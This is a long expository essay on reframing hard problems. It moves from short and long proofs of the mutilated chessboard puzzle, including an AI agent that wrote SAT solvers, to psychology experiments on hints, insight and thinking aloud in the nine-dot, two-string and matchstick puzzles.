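Marking the colors doesn't allow a shorter resolution proof. As Heule and colleagues explain, the marking amounts to choosing some of the clauses. The chosen clauses require at least one domino on each black square and allow at most one on each white square. They still contradict each other, because the 32 black squares need 32 different dominoes and the 30 white squares have room for only 30. But any proof from these clauses is also a proof from the full set, so it can't be shorter than the shortest proof from the full set, which is exponentially long.

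The same clauses become easy for a system that can count. Cutting planes, a proof system that works with inequalities, gives each possible domino the value 1 if it is on the board and 0 if it isn't. The proof then takes three main steps:

1. For each of the 32 black squares, the dominoes that could cover it add up to at least 1. Every domino covers exactly one black square, so adding up all 32 inequalities shows that there are at least 32 dominoes.
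2. For each of the 30 white squares, the dominoes that could cover it add up to at most 1. Adding these up shows that there are at most 30 dominoes.
3. No number is both at least 32 and at most 30.

Clauses are bad at expressing totals. Stating that at least 32 of these 108 dominoes are on the board takes about 10^27 clauses if they use only the same 108 variables. A reasoner limited to such clauses has no practical way to write down the one fact that matters, even if it can see every square and its color.

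Counting also makes the work easy to divide. Eight workers can take one column each:

- The first column lacks a white corner, so it has three white squares and four black ones. A vertical domino covers one of each. The horizontal dominoes that reach into the second column must therefore cover one more black square than white squares in the first. In the second column they cover one more white square than black squares.
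- The second column has four squares of each color, so after the incoming dominoes it again has one more black square left than white. It passes the same imbalance on to the third, and so on along the board.
- In the last column, the incoming dominoes again cover one more white square than black squares. But this column also lacks a white corner, so it has two black squares too many, and no further column to pass them to.

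Each worker needs one column of the board and one number from a neighbor. Without the colors, a worker would have to give the next one a note covering every possible pattern of squares already taken, up to 256 patterns on the ordinary board. The critics in the dispute over amplification worried that creative work has too much state for one worker to hand to another. Here the amount of state depends on the representation, and coloring the squares reduces it to a single number.

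An earlier column-by-column method did not use the number. In *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), Bryant and Heule had a solver scan the board from left to right while keeping a compact description of which horizontal dominoes could cross into the next column. This approach and a related one that used counting handled boards of up to 128 by 128.

*Apply All, Prove Once* combines the two ideas. It uses extended resolution, which also lets a proof define new variables, and these store the imbalance between colors. To limit the number of variables, the proof records only the remainder when the imbalance is divided by three. Dividing by two would fail because the final imbalance is two, which leaves the same remainder as zero. The proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to 140 by 140. In the same standard format, proofs from all the earlier methods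 that Bryant and colleagues compared exceed a million clauses from 50 by 50 onwards. If the proof may also state a pattern once and reuse it, the limit rises to 384 by 384, and at about that size the proof becomes shorter than the description of the puzzle.

The researchers designed the counters themselves, so they succeeded in stating and checking the reframing, not in finding it. Bryant and colleagues could generate proofs for boards larger than 1,000 by 1,000, but could check them only up to 420 by 420. On larger boards, one of the checking programs takes more than 30,000 seconds.

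### Without loss of satisfaction

Heule, Kiesl and Biere also found a short argument that uses neither colors nor counting. Suppose a covering of the board has two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other. Two vertical dominoes would fill the same two-by-two block, so swapping them in gives another covering. A solver looking for a covering can therefore ignore every arrangement that contains such a horizontal pair.

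They rule out a second pattern, a horizontal domino on top of two vertical ones, in the same way. Moving the vertical dominoes up one square and the horizontal one down two covers the same six squares. The replacements can't go on forever, because each replacement of the first kind adds vertical dominoes and each of the second kind moves a horizontal one down. So if the board had a covering, it would have one without either pattern.

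Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning "without loss of generality", and Heule and colleagues call their version "without loss of satisfaction". A resolution step can only add clauses that follow from the existing ones. PR, short for propagation redundancy, also lets a proof add a clause that doesn't follow from them, as long as a solution would still exist if there was one before. Each such clause comes with a witness, the replacement arrangement, so a checker can quickly confirm that the clause meets this condition.

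Ruling out both patterns everywhere on an n by n board takes on the order of n³ extra clauses. This leaves so few arrangements that an ordinary SAT solver can finish the proof. Heule and colleagues produced a proof for the 50 by 50 board in about a second.

Checking took much longer. SAT solvers have had bugs that went unnoticed for years because the solvers output only the word "unsatisfiable". Since 2016, the main track of the SAT Competition has required proofs. The strongest checkers are formally verified, meaning that a machine-checked proof shows they work correctly. No such checker was available for PR, so the researchers converted their proofs into DRAT, an older format that spells out more of the reasoning.

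| Board | Steps in the PR proof | Steps after conversion to DRAT | Unverified check of the PR proof | Verified check of the DRAT proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 7,598 | 501,766 | 0.7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 30 by 30 | 22,879 | 2,489,657 | 6 seconds | 99 seconds |
| 40 by 40 | 48,967 | 7,776,380 | 33 seconds | 518 seconds |
| 50 by 50 | 91,665 | 18,845,988 | 134 seconds | 1,703 seconds |

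For the largest board, conversion and trimming took another 35 minutes on top of the 28 minutes for the verified check. A computer can do all this in about an hour, but nobody could read 18.8 million steps. A person who wants to be convinced is better off with the two swaps and a picture of the dominoes.

Heule and colleagues found the swaps in proofs produced by a modified version of the SAT solver Lingeling, which wasn't especially good at this puzzle. They noticed some clauses that were only two items long. Each ruled out a pair of dominoes, and the witness beside it gave the equivalent arrangement. The researchers recognized a general pattern, worked out how to use it across the whole board, and wrote a program to list the clauses. They argued that computers should find their own short arguments instead of imitating human ones.

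This resembles Christiano's proposal to replace insight with search and evaluation, and it shows that local checks leave out part of the evaluation. A proof checker would have accepted the useful two-item clauses and thousands of useless ones, because all of them were valid. Someone had to look at the whole proof and wonder why a few lines were so short to see which ones were worth generalizing.

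The swaps also make each check less local. A person can check a resolution step by looking only at the two clauses it combines, but checking a swap requires knowing that no other condition depends on the dominoes being moved. If the puzzle also required one particular domino to lie horizontally, replacing it with a vertical one might destroy the only covering, though all the old resolution steps would still be valid. Bryant and colleagues point out that a DRAT step can also depend on the absence of a clause. A program can search the complete list of conditions each time, but a person who sees only one step can't tell what is missing from that list.

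### Solvers written by an AI agent

Heule and colleagues hoped that a solver with better search rules would produce such short proofs by itself. In 2026 an AI agent wrote programs for the puzzle without human help, though the program that solved every test board used counting instead of swaps.

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver for each of 189 families of SAT problems, including mutilated chessboards. The agent had no web access. For each family, it got most of the problems to practice on, two hours to work and up to ten trial runs. The researchers then tested the solver on problems they had held back. They ran this whole process three times per family, with a different proof format each time.

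They had held back five chessboard problems, of which the best competition-winning solver managed two. The three programs from the agent differed widely:

- In DRAT, the program swept diagonally across the board and kept track of which squares were taken. It solved three of the five.
- In DPR, a format for proofs by propagation redundancy, the program solved one. Its proofs contained only ordinary resolution-style steps, so it made no use of the swaps that the format allows.
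- In VeriPB, a format that can count, the program turned the clauses into inequalities and combined them into a contradiction. It solved all five, with a score for speed and success about 13,000 times better than the competition solver's, even with checking time included.

The agent recovered the kind of argument that makes the puzzle easy, although its solver was given only bare clauses and no information about colors. It probably didn't have to discover that argument, because the model had learned from decades of published work on SAT. Green and colleagues found that its programs generally combined known methods instead of inventing new ones. In that respect, the agent was more like the chess players than like a beginner with a blank grid.

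With one agent per format and only five test boards, some of the difference between the programs may be due to chance. The order of the results still fits the theory, since the only program to solve every board was the one whose proof format allowed counting. People had chosen that format before the agent started.

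## Nine dots and two strings: what a hint can supply

Someone who finds a new way to frame a problem can often state it in one sentence. Psychologists have tested how much such a sentence helps other people, mostly with the nine-dot problem, which Norman Maier published in 1930. The solver has to connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line.

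Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, put the usual success rate at less than 5% after ten minutes. One solution goes as follows:

1. Start at the top left dot and draw right through the top row, stopping one space past the last dot.
2. Draw diagonally down to the left, through the right-hand dot of the middle row and the middle dot of the bottom row, stopping one space below the bottom left dot.
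3. Draw straight up through the left column to the top left dot.
4. Draw diagonally down to the right, through the center dot to the bottom right one.

Two of the three turns are on blank paper outside the square. The traditional explanation of the difficulty is that people see a square and treat its edge as a boundary, although the instructions don't mention one. The phrase "think outside the box" may come from this puzzle.

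### Telling people to leave the square

In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to draw lines outside the square. People did so but often still couldn't solve the puzzle, which suggests that the imagined boundary isn't the only obstacle. *Training for Insight*, by Kershaw and Ohlsson, reports that the instruction worked only together with hints that gave away part of the solution, such as where to start. When Weisberg and Alba also drew the first line for people, 62% succeeded, according to Kershaw's *Key Actions in Insight Problems* (2004).

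Even people who have solved the puzzle can have this trouble. In a 2006 study that Ormerod and colleagues describe, 40 people who said they had solved it tried again. Sixteen failed in two attempts of 30 seconds each, and 11 still hadn't managed it after ten attempts. Thirteen of the 16 had drawn lines outside the square. They seem to have remembered roughly the sentence that Weisberg and Alba used as a hint but forgotten the drawing.

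### Several obstacles at once

Kershaw and Ohlsson suspected that people don't much mind running a line past the last dot, but are reluctant to turn where there is no dot. They pointed to variants of the puzzle that James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle had tested. In those tests, 88% of people succeeded within four attempts when every turn could be on a dot, compared with 27% when one turn had to be on blank paper.

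To test the idea, they gave 30 students exercises that required crossing lines or turning on blank paper, and gave another 30 students exercises in which every turn was on a dot. A third group of 30 had no practice. On a variant of the nine-dot problem, 63% of the first group succeeded, compared with 27% of the second and 37% of the third. Within the first group, 17 of the 19 students who had done most of the exercises correctly solved the variant, but only 2 of the other 11 did. Some of that gap may simply reflect differences in how good the students were at dot puzzles.

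The same practice helped much less with the original nine dots. Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne, in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, concluded that the puzzle has several obstacles: the dots look like a complete figure, children's dot puzzles have taught people to turn on dots, and nothing indicates what shape the finished drawing will have. If so, removing any one obstacle should help only a little. If there are three independent obstacles, and people have a one in four chance of getting past each, about 1.6% will solve the puzzle. Removing one obstacle raises this to about 6%, and removing two raises it to 25%.

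In the first of three experiments, 160 people practiced turning either on blank paper or on dots. In the second, 120 people learned either the outline of the solution or an irrelevant shape, without hearing what it was for. The third combined the useful kinds of practice and added explanations and feedback.

| Preparation | Solved the nine-dot problem |
|---|---|
| Turning on dots | 1 of 80 |
| Turning on blank paper | 12 of 80 |
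| An irrelevant shape | 1 of 60 |
| The shape of the solution | 7 of 60 |
| Turning on blank paper and the shape of the solution, with explanations and feedback | 12 of 30 |

The people in the last row knew nearly everything about the solution that can be put into words. The researchers had told them that it would have the shape they had just learned, and that they had to draw outside the dots and turn in the empty space. Even so, only 12 of the 30 succeeded. Kershaw later gave another group the same training and also drew the first line for them, and again 12 of 30 succeeded.

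The boundary explanation is partly right, though. Of the 30 trained people in the last row, 12 never drew a line outside the square. Another 30 had the same training but worked on a version with the top row of dots shifted one place to the right, so that the dots no longer formed a square. Only two of them stayed within the dots. The square therefore holds back even people who know they have to leave it. But only about half of those with the shifted row found the solution, so most of the difficulty remains once people have left the square.

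Kershaw called turning a line on blank paper the "key action", because it separated solvers from non-solvers much better than drawing outside the dots did. Across four versions of the puzzle, 83% of trained people drew outside the dots but only 47% solved it. In the two versions that required two unaided turns on blank paper, 29 of 60 people made both correctly, and 27 solved the puzzle. This is less informative than it looks, because someone who has made both turns in the right places has almost finished the drawing.

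### Seeing too late that the lines will run out

In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed a different explanation, often called the progress-monitoring theory. They think people choose the line that covers the most dots, then check whether it covers at least the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. People try something new only when no available line meets this standard.

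For someone who stays inside the square, the puzzle can go like this:

- Nine dots and four lines require 2.25 dots per line. The top row covers three, which is more than enough.
- Six dots and three lines require two per line. Going down the right side covers two more.
- Four dots and two lines again require two per line. Going left along the bottom covers two more.
- The center dot and the middle dot on the left remain, with one line to cover both. No straight line from the bottom row does.

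Failed attempts at the nine-dot problem look fine until the last line. Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) explain in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving* that there are many ways to make satisfactory progress with the first three lines, so people keep trying them. Someone who can plan several lines ahead sees the failure sooner.

The theory predicts that a hint can help by making people fail earlier. After a diagonal from corner to corner, for example, a solver who stays inside the square falls short on the third line instead of the fourth. In *Modelling insight*, Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues report that in the 2001 experiments, a first line that stayed inside the square helped more than one that extended outside it. If the boundary were the main obstacle, the line extending outside should have helped more, because it shows people that they may leave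 the square. Failing earlier doesn't make people solve the puzzle quickly, however. Of the people who received the first line in one of these experiments, 6% succeeded within ten attempts, and 47% after ten more.

Ormerod and colleagues tested the prediction again with a version that allows only three lines. The dots have some width, so three long, slightly slanted lines can each cross a whole row and meet far outside the square. A solver who stays inside the square falls short straight after the first line. Although this version sounds harder, 24 of 69 people solved it, compared with 9 of 67 who got the usual four-line version.

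All the participants then saw the solution to their puzzle, and half an hour later each group tried the other puzzle. Of 69 people, 29 solved the four-line version, about three times the earlier rate. The three-line version was no easier for people who had first worked on four lines. So a worked example of a related puzzle helped about as much as the best training by Kershaw and colleagues, although the experiments differed too much for a close comparison. Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that three lines make people see the dots as three rows instead of a four-sided square.

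They also propose that the new idea comes from comparing failed attempts. A solver notices that the lines differ in length and angle, and starts to vary these on purpose. A group could divide this work, since failed drawings are easy to keep and pass around. In *Modelling insight*, the researchers built a computer program that works this way, and like people, it solved the puzzle in fewer than 5% of its runs. But they gave the program its starting representation, so it can't show how a solver arrives at one.

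### The search that is left after the reframing

Letting the lines leave the square also makes the search much larger. Five points determine four connected lines: the start, three turns and the end. If all five have to be dots, there are 9 × 8⁴ = 36,864 ways to draw the lines, and none of them works. Adding one ring of blank positions around the square gives 25 possible points and 25 × 24⁴ ways, about 8.3 million. Some work, but nearly all fail. On real paper a line can end anywhere, so Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, in *Insight and search in Katona's Five-Square problem*, describe the new problem space as almost infinite.

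The hint helps few students working alone for a few minutes in a laboratory, but it might be enough for a large group that can search. Someone who knows that lines may turn on blank paper, and thinks of limiting the turns to 25 positions, could divide the 8.3 million possible drawings among helpers. Each helper would only have to check whether the lines touch all nine dots. Without the hint, the same group could try all 36,864 drawings that turn only at dots and find that none works.

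In the five-square problem, 16 sticks form a cross made of five squares, and the solver has to leave four squares of the same size by moving exactly three sticks. To do this, the solver has to realize that the cross may break into two separate parts. Öllinger and colleagues gave people 15 minutes to solve it. After five minutes, they showed one group a stick that had to move and another group a place where a stick had to go. After ten minutes, they gave each group the other hint.

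Neither hint had a significant effect by itself. With both hints, 28 of 41 people in one group and 31 of 42 in the other solved the puzzle, compared with 18 of the 42 who got no hints. People had only five minutes with the first hint before they got the second, so it might have helped more if they had had longer. Another 42 people did the puzzle in reverse, starting with the separate groups and making the cross. All succeeded, most almost immediately, which suggests that breaking up the cross is a real obstacle and not just another move to search for.

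In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014) also added hints to the nine-dot problem one at a time. The first suggested a route, the second also marked the dot where lines meet, and the third added the turning points on blank paper. People given hints solved the problem more often than people without them, but the third hint left little of the solution to find.

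A solver may also need more than one hint, at different moments. Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015), in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, tracked the moves of 129 people online. Most got stuck and resumed searching several times, rather than going through a single impasse followed by a single insight.

The eight-coin problem, which the chess players found as hard as everyone else did, can be used to compare two hints that convey the same reframing. The solver must arrange the coins so that each touches exactly three others, which is possible only if coins can lie on top of each other. The solution has two groups, each with three coins touching on the table and a fourth on top. In earlier experiments, some researchers hinted at stacking by placing one coin flat on another at the start, and others by leaning a coin against the edge of another. The two hints produced conflicting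 results.

In 2024 experiments with 128 students at Surrey University, half saw a coin lying flat on another and half saw a tilted one. Both arrangements show that the solution may use three dimensions. But a tilted coin plainly doesn't touch three others, so it also shows which coin to move first. Students who saw the tilted coin solved the puzzle significantly more often, and more of them began by moving it. The tilted coin helped most when no move on the flat table seemed to make progress. Every student got a hint, so the experiments don't measure how much the idea of stacking helps by itself.

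The people who designed all these hints already knew the solutions, such as which line to draw or which coin to tilt. Their results show how much a reframing helps someone who receives it, but a group working on an unsolved problem has nobody who knows which hint to give.

### The swinging cord

Maier also studied a hint that he never put into words. In his two-string experiment of 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords and other objects. People soon found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier kept asking for another way. He was waiting for them to tie something heavy, such as the pliers, to one cord, set it swinging, fetch the other cord and catch the first as it came near.

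When people were stuck, Maier walked past one of the cords and set it swinging slightly, as if by accident. Of 61 people, 24 thought of the pendulum without a hint, and 23 more did so after hints. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the experiment famous in a 1977 paper on what people know about their own thinking. They wrote that people typically found the solution within 45 seconds after the cord moved.

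Maier then asked people how they had got the idea. Many answered that it had just come to them, or that nothing else was left to try. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questions. One participant, a psychology professor, described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees.

Some of these people might have found the solution without the cord, but so many found it within a minute of the cord's movement that coincidence is unlikely. They may have noticed the cord move, though, and then forgotten it or thought that an accident wasn't worth mentioning. Another of Maier's results is harder to explain in this way. Before he set the cord swinging, he showed some people a weight twirling on a string, which didn't help. Those people said that the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the cord had.

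Once a person thinks of a pendulum, they have little left to search for, unlike in the nine-dot problem. Any fairly heavy object will do, although Kershaw notes that people are slow to see pliers as a weight because they know them as a tool. The reasoning is also easy to write down and check. A weighted cord will swing, a swinging cord comes closer, and a person holding the other cord can catch it. A checker would be right to accept each of these steps, but none of them explains how to get a stuck person to think of a pendulum, and someone who relied on the professor's explanation would tell that person to think about monkeys.

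## Matchstick arithmetic: can a reframing be put into words as it happens?

Maier questioned people only after they had solved his puzzle, when some may have forgotten what gave them the idea. People who talk while they work have less time to forget, so several psychologists have asked people to talk while working on insight problems, most recently matchstick arithmetic, which takes one small hand movement to solve.

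The solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks, and has to make it true by moving one stick. The stick has to stay in the equation, and a slanted stick doesn't count as a I. One example is

VI = VII + I.

Moving a stick from the VII to the VI gives VII = VI + I. Another example is

III = III + III.

This time, the solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign and gives III = III = III. Moving sticks between the numbers never works. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, gave both problems to 20 students in Hamburg. The students typically solved the first in well under a minute, but more than half failed to solve the second within the five-minute limit.

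### Habits from ordinary arithmetic

The experiment tested Ohlsson's theory of representational change. According to the theory, a new problem brings to mind what the solver knows about similar ones, and this knowledge determines which moves the solver considers. If none of them works, the solver reaches an impasse. A change in how the solver represents the problem brings other knowledge to mind, and with it other moves. Knoblich and colleagues described two ways the representation can change.

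In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about what is allowed. In school arithmetic, nobody may change a number at will or turn a plus sign into an equals sign, and an equation is supposed to state a calculation, not a tautology such as III = III. The puzzle allows all three. The researchers expected people to give up an assumption more easily if it had narrow scope, meaning that little else in the representation changes with it. They pictured an equation as a tree, with the whole equation at the top, expressions such as III + III below it, and single numbers at the bottom. They therefore expected people to drop assumptions about single numbers, which have narrow scope, before assumptions about the form of the whole equation, which have wide scope and should go last.

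In chunk decomposition, the solver takes apart a pattern that normally looks like one thing. VII is a loose chunk because its parts, a V and two I's, are themselves symbols, while X is a tight chunk because a single slanted stick means nothing. In XI = III + III, the solver has to turn the X into a V by sliding one of its sticks, which gives VI = III + III. Tight chunks should be harder to break up than loose ones.

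Knoblich and colleagues described both as the mind's responses to repeated failure, and did not think that people do either on purpose.

| Example | Solution | What has to change | Median time, first problem of this type | Median time, second problem of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A number | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and an operator | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
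| III = III + III | III = III = III | An operator and the form of the equation | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by splitting the X | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |

The times on the first problems are in the predicted order, and experiments with 38 people in Munich and 78 in Chicago confirmed that order. The second row is a weak test of scope, though, because it requires the solver to give up two assumptions and the first row requires only one.

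A further experiment with 34 students separated the obstacles better. Sixteen began with a problem that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which is solved by turning one stick upright to give VI = III + III. The usual version requires the reverse move, turning a plus sign into an equals sign. The new version ends in an ordinary sum, a form that school arithmetic doesn't teach people to avoid. All 16 students solved it, compared with 11 of the 18 who started with the usual version. For problems that required splitting an X, the second equals sign made little difference, as 11 of 16 students succeeded with it and 11 of 18 without it. So people seem to have separate difficulties with the form of an equation and the shape of a numeral. Knoblich and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent evidence that people store their knowledge of arithmetic as constraints.

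### One example is nearly enough

The last column of the table shows how well this reframing can be passed on. When students ran out of time, the researchers told them the solution, and most then solved the next problem of the same type in a few seconds. The Chicago students solved 66% of their first set of problems and 96% of their second. Changing the numbers and their order in the second set made little difference. For problems like III = III + III, students who got the same problem again took a median of 6 seconds, and those who got different numbers in a different order took 19.

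The reframing helps more here than it did with the nine dots, probably because it leaves little to search. Someone who knows that the operators may change has four sticks to consider, two in the equals sign and two in the plus sign.

A group could also find this solution without anybody having the idea, if it divides the work well. The equation III = III + III has 13 sticks. Suppose each of 13 helpers takes one stick and tries it everywhere else, upright and flat. The helper with the upright stick of the plus sign will eventually lay it flat and make an equals sign. But someone who sees the equation as three numbers would naturally appoint three helpers, one for each number. Nobody would touch the plus sign, and all three would correctly report that rearranging their number doesn't fix the equation.

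The solution is easy to state and takes a few seconds to check, but a checker who expects an ordinary sum might reject it, as with the overlapping pens.

### Where people look

Eye movements can be recorded without relying on what people can say about their thinking. In a 2001 experiment, 24 students in Chicago worked on three matchstick problems while a device tracked their gaze. As they got stuck on the two harder problems, their eyes moved less and rested longer on one spot. At first, they directed more of their longer looks at the numbers than at the operators, as would be expected if they assumed the operators couldn't change.

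Nine of the 24 participants solved III = III + III. In the last third of their working time, these nine shifted their longer looks towards the plus and equals signs, while the other 15 didn't. Similarly, people who solved XI = III + III looked more at the XI towards the end. This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that the shift came before the idea, because the last third of a successful attempt includes time when the solver has already thought of turning the stick and is checking that it works.

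*The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić and colleagues, 2019) combined eye tracking on matchstick problems with people's reports of their "Aha!" experience. Solvers often paid more and more attention to the crucial part of the equation before they found the solution. The earlier this began, the less sudden and surprising the solution felt. A reframing that seems sudden may therefore begin gradually, in a way that an eye tracker can detect before the solver has anything to report.

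### Can talking get in the way?

Jonathan Schooler had found that people who describe a face they have seen are worse at recognizing it afterwards. He and a colleague called this verbal overshadowing, because putting something into words draws attention to the parts that words can capture and away from the rest. If insight depends on processes that people can't report, talking might interfere with it in the same way.

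Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) tested whether a reframing can be put into words as it happens in the four experiments of *Thoughts Beyond Words*. In one of their insight problems, a dealer is offered a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." and knows that it is a fake. The solver has to realize that nobody alive in 544 B.C. could have known when Christ would be born.

In the first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems. After two minutes, everyone took a 90-second break. One group spent it writing down their approach to the problem and any solutions they had tried. The other group did a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group 45.8%, although the writing group had spent longer thinking about them.

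To test whether the crossword had helped by giving people a rest, the second experiment, with 123 students, added a group that worked without a break. That group solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for the writers, so writing seems to have hurt performance.

In both experiments, the writers were already somewhat behind after two minutes, before they had written anything. They knew from the start that they would have to describe their approach, and people may work differently when they expect to explain themselves. But the early gaps were small, and the one in the first experiment could easily be due to chance.

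In their notes, a few students also wrote down a correct solution to one problem without realizing it was correct. A supervisor reading the notes as they were written could have told them. In this problem, a steel pyramid is balanced upside down on a $100 bill, and the solver must remove the bill without disturbing the pyramid. The solution is to destroy the bill, which people assume they mustn't do.

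In the third and fourth experiments, students thought aloud throughout, and the experimenter prompted them after 15 seconds of silence. They worked on three insight problems and three ordinary reasoning problems of similar difficulty. In the third experiment, talking lowered the success rate on the insight problems but not on the others. The fourth experiment repeated this with new students, and those who talked did 35 percentage points worse on the insight problems and less than two points worse on the ordinary ones. This suggests that talking did more than take up effort, since that alone should have hurt performance on both kinds of problem.

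Half the students in the fourth experiment also got a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should try another. The hint did not help with the insight problems. Among those who got it, talking lowered scores by 22 points on the insight problems and 29 on the ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues suggested that the hint made people search their memory for a trick even when there was none, and that talking disrupted this search. They had not predicted the result, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

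### Later tests of verbal overshadowing

The large effect has not held up well. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg tested the candle problem, in which the solver must attach a candle to a wall by seeing that a box of tacks can serve as a shelf. They found no difference between 34 people who thought aloud and 18 who worked in silence. According to Macchi's (2025) review of the dispute, a 2013 study by Fleck and Weisberg also found no difference on any of its insight problems.

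In *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty criticized the 1993 experiments because at least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. Someone thinking in pictures has to translate them into words to think aloud, whether or not the problem needs an insight. They also thought that the participants had too little practice at thinking aloud.

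They gave 80 students 32 problems, eight of each kind, with four minutes for each problem. Half of the students thought aloud.

| Kind of problem | Solved in silence | Solved while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, needs an insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial, needs an insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal, ordinary | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial, ordinary | 41% | 35% |

Talking slightly lowered success on spatial problems and, if anything, raised it on verbal ones. When people talked, their success rate was lower on 14 of the 16 spatial problems and on 3 of the 16 verbal ones. The effect of talking did not differ significantly between problems that needed an insight and problems that didn't.

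These results make a loss of 35 points on insight problems unlikely, but scores varied so much between students that a loss of about ten is still possible. The averages also exclude problems that fewer than a fifth of the silent students solved. One of these was the puzzle of making four triangles from six matches, which two of the 40 silent students solved and none of the 40 who talked. Excluding such problems is reasonable, because so few successes provide little evidence, but it means we can't determine from this study whether talking interferes with the hardest reframings.

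Thinking aloud also differs from explaining. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set the standard for research with verbal reports, argued that people can voice their thoughts without changing them, apart from some slowing down. Asking for reasons is different, because people then have to think of reasons. Gilhooly and colleagues told their students not to explain anything. In the first two experiments by Schooler and colleagues, participants in the writing group had to describe their strategies, which is closer to what a supervisor would ask for. The studies of thinking aloud did not repeat that test. A student thesis, *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving* (Nkenguruke, 2026), did compare silence, thinking aloud and explaining. It found no significant effect on solution rates, but with 28 participants, a drop of ten percentage points could easily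 have gone undetected.

Ball and colleagues found that people solved more insight problems when they repeated words or heard irrelevant speech, which kept their inner speech busy, than when they worked in silence or thought aloud. In an experiment with word-association puzzles, however, suppressing inner speech made insight harder.

In Lane and Schooler (2004), *Skimming the surface*, people read a story and tried to recall a similar one from earlier. Those who thought aloud were more likely to recall a story that resembled it only on the surface, and less likely to recall one with the same underlying structure. This may matter for reframing, because recalling an old problem with the same structure can help someone see the current one in a new way.

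On this evidence, thinking aloud probably doesn't harm insight much in general, though it may harm it a little when the problem is spatial. The ten-point loss from writing about one's strategy appeared twice in the same laboratory, and nobody has clearly confirmed or refuted it.

### What people say before and after a success

All these studies test whether talking changes the result. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, examined what people say. They recorded 189 people thinking aloud while working on five matchstick problems, with four minutes for each. One group's problems all needed the same type of change, while the other group's each needed a different type. People learned whether an answer was right, but were not told the solution if they ran out of time.

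According to the researchers' statistical model, the success rate in the group given one type of problem rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth. In the other group it stayed between 32% and 39%. So people can reuse a reframing they found themselves, not only one that someone has shown them.

Once they had solved one problem, people whose problems were all of one type solved 84% of the rest, compared with 44% for people whose problems were of different types. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the problems rather than from learning. The success rate was 81% for the easiest type and 19% for the hardest, the one with the two equals signs. Someone in the single-type group who had solved a problem had probably been given an easy type, so the remaining problems were just as easy, whereas someone in the mixed group had probably solved the easiest problem and had harder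 ones left.

Nasvytis and Fan split the recordings into short utterances and trained a program to identify, from the words alone, which stage an utterance came from, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Stages that the program had to tell apart | One type of problem | Different types |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first success, and the first success | 64% | 75% |
| Before the first success, and later successes | 63% | 63% |
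| The first success, and later successes | 55% | 49% |

People do talk differently when they succeed, but this doesn't show that their talk changes before the insight comes. Every problem before the first success is by definition a failure, while the recording of the first success includes whatever the person said after the idea came, such as the answer. The program may therefore have learned what people say once they know the solution. Testing whether the talk changes earlier would require cutting each recording off before the idea appears.

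People mentioned about two fewer possible moves on the first problem they solved than on the earlier ones they had failed to solve. Nasvytis and Fan read this as a narrower search, but the same problem of interpretation applies, because failed attempts always lasted the full four minutes, which left more time to mention moves.

A language model, GPT-5.1, also sorted the utterances by their role, such as proposing a move, testing it, or naming the type of problem. In the group with one type of problem, remarks that named the type or noted a similarity to an earlier problem rose from 0.3% of utterances during the first success to 2.1% during later ones. They stayed close to zero in the other group. Nasvytis and Fan concluded that people can report an insight they can reuse, even if what led up to it remains hard to put into words.

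The first half of that conclusion has direct support, though 2.1% is only about one utterance in 50. People who had learned the trick usually used it without naming it. When the program compared what two people said about the same problem, it picked out the one who had already seen that type of problem 49% of the time, no better than chance. The second half rests mostly on the absence of such remarks before the first success and on earlier research. Since everyone in the study talked, the results also can't show whether talking made the problems harder.

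### Asking for every step

A supervisor who asks for every step in words will probably get a usable record of the solution. "Turn the upright stick of the plus sign" is short, complete and easy to check, and the next person can use it within seconds. The record of how the solver found it is likely to be poorer. It may list several failed moves, then a pause, then the answer.

Asking solvers afterwards is not a good way to fill the gap. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared reports people gave during four tasks with reports they gave afterwards. Talking during the task changed people's accuracy in two of the four. The later reports contained substantial forgetting or invention in all four. This fits with Maier's participants, who rarely mentioned the moving cord. A supervisor who insists on a reason for the decisive step may get one the solver made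 up in good faith.

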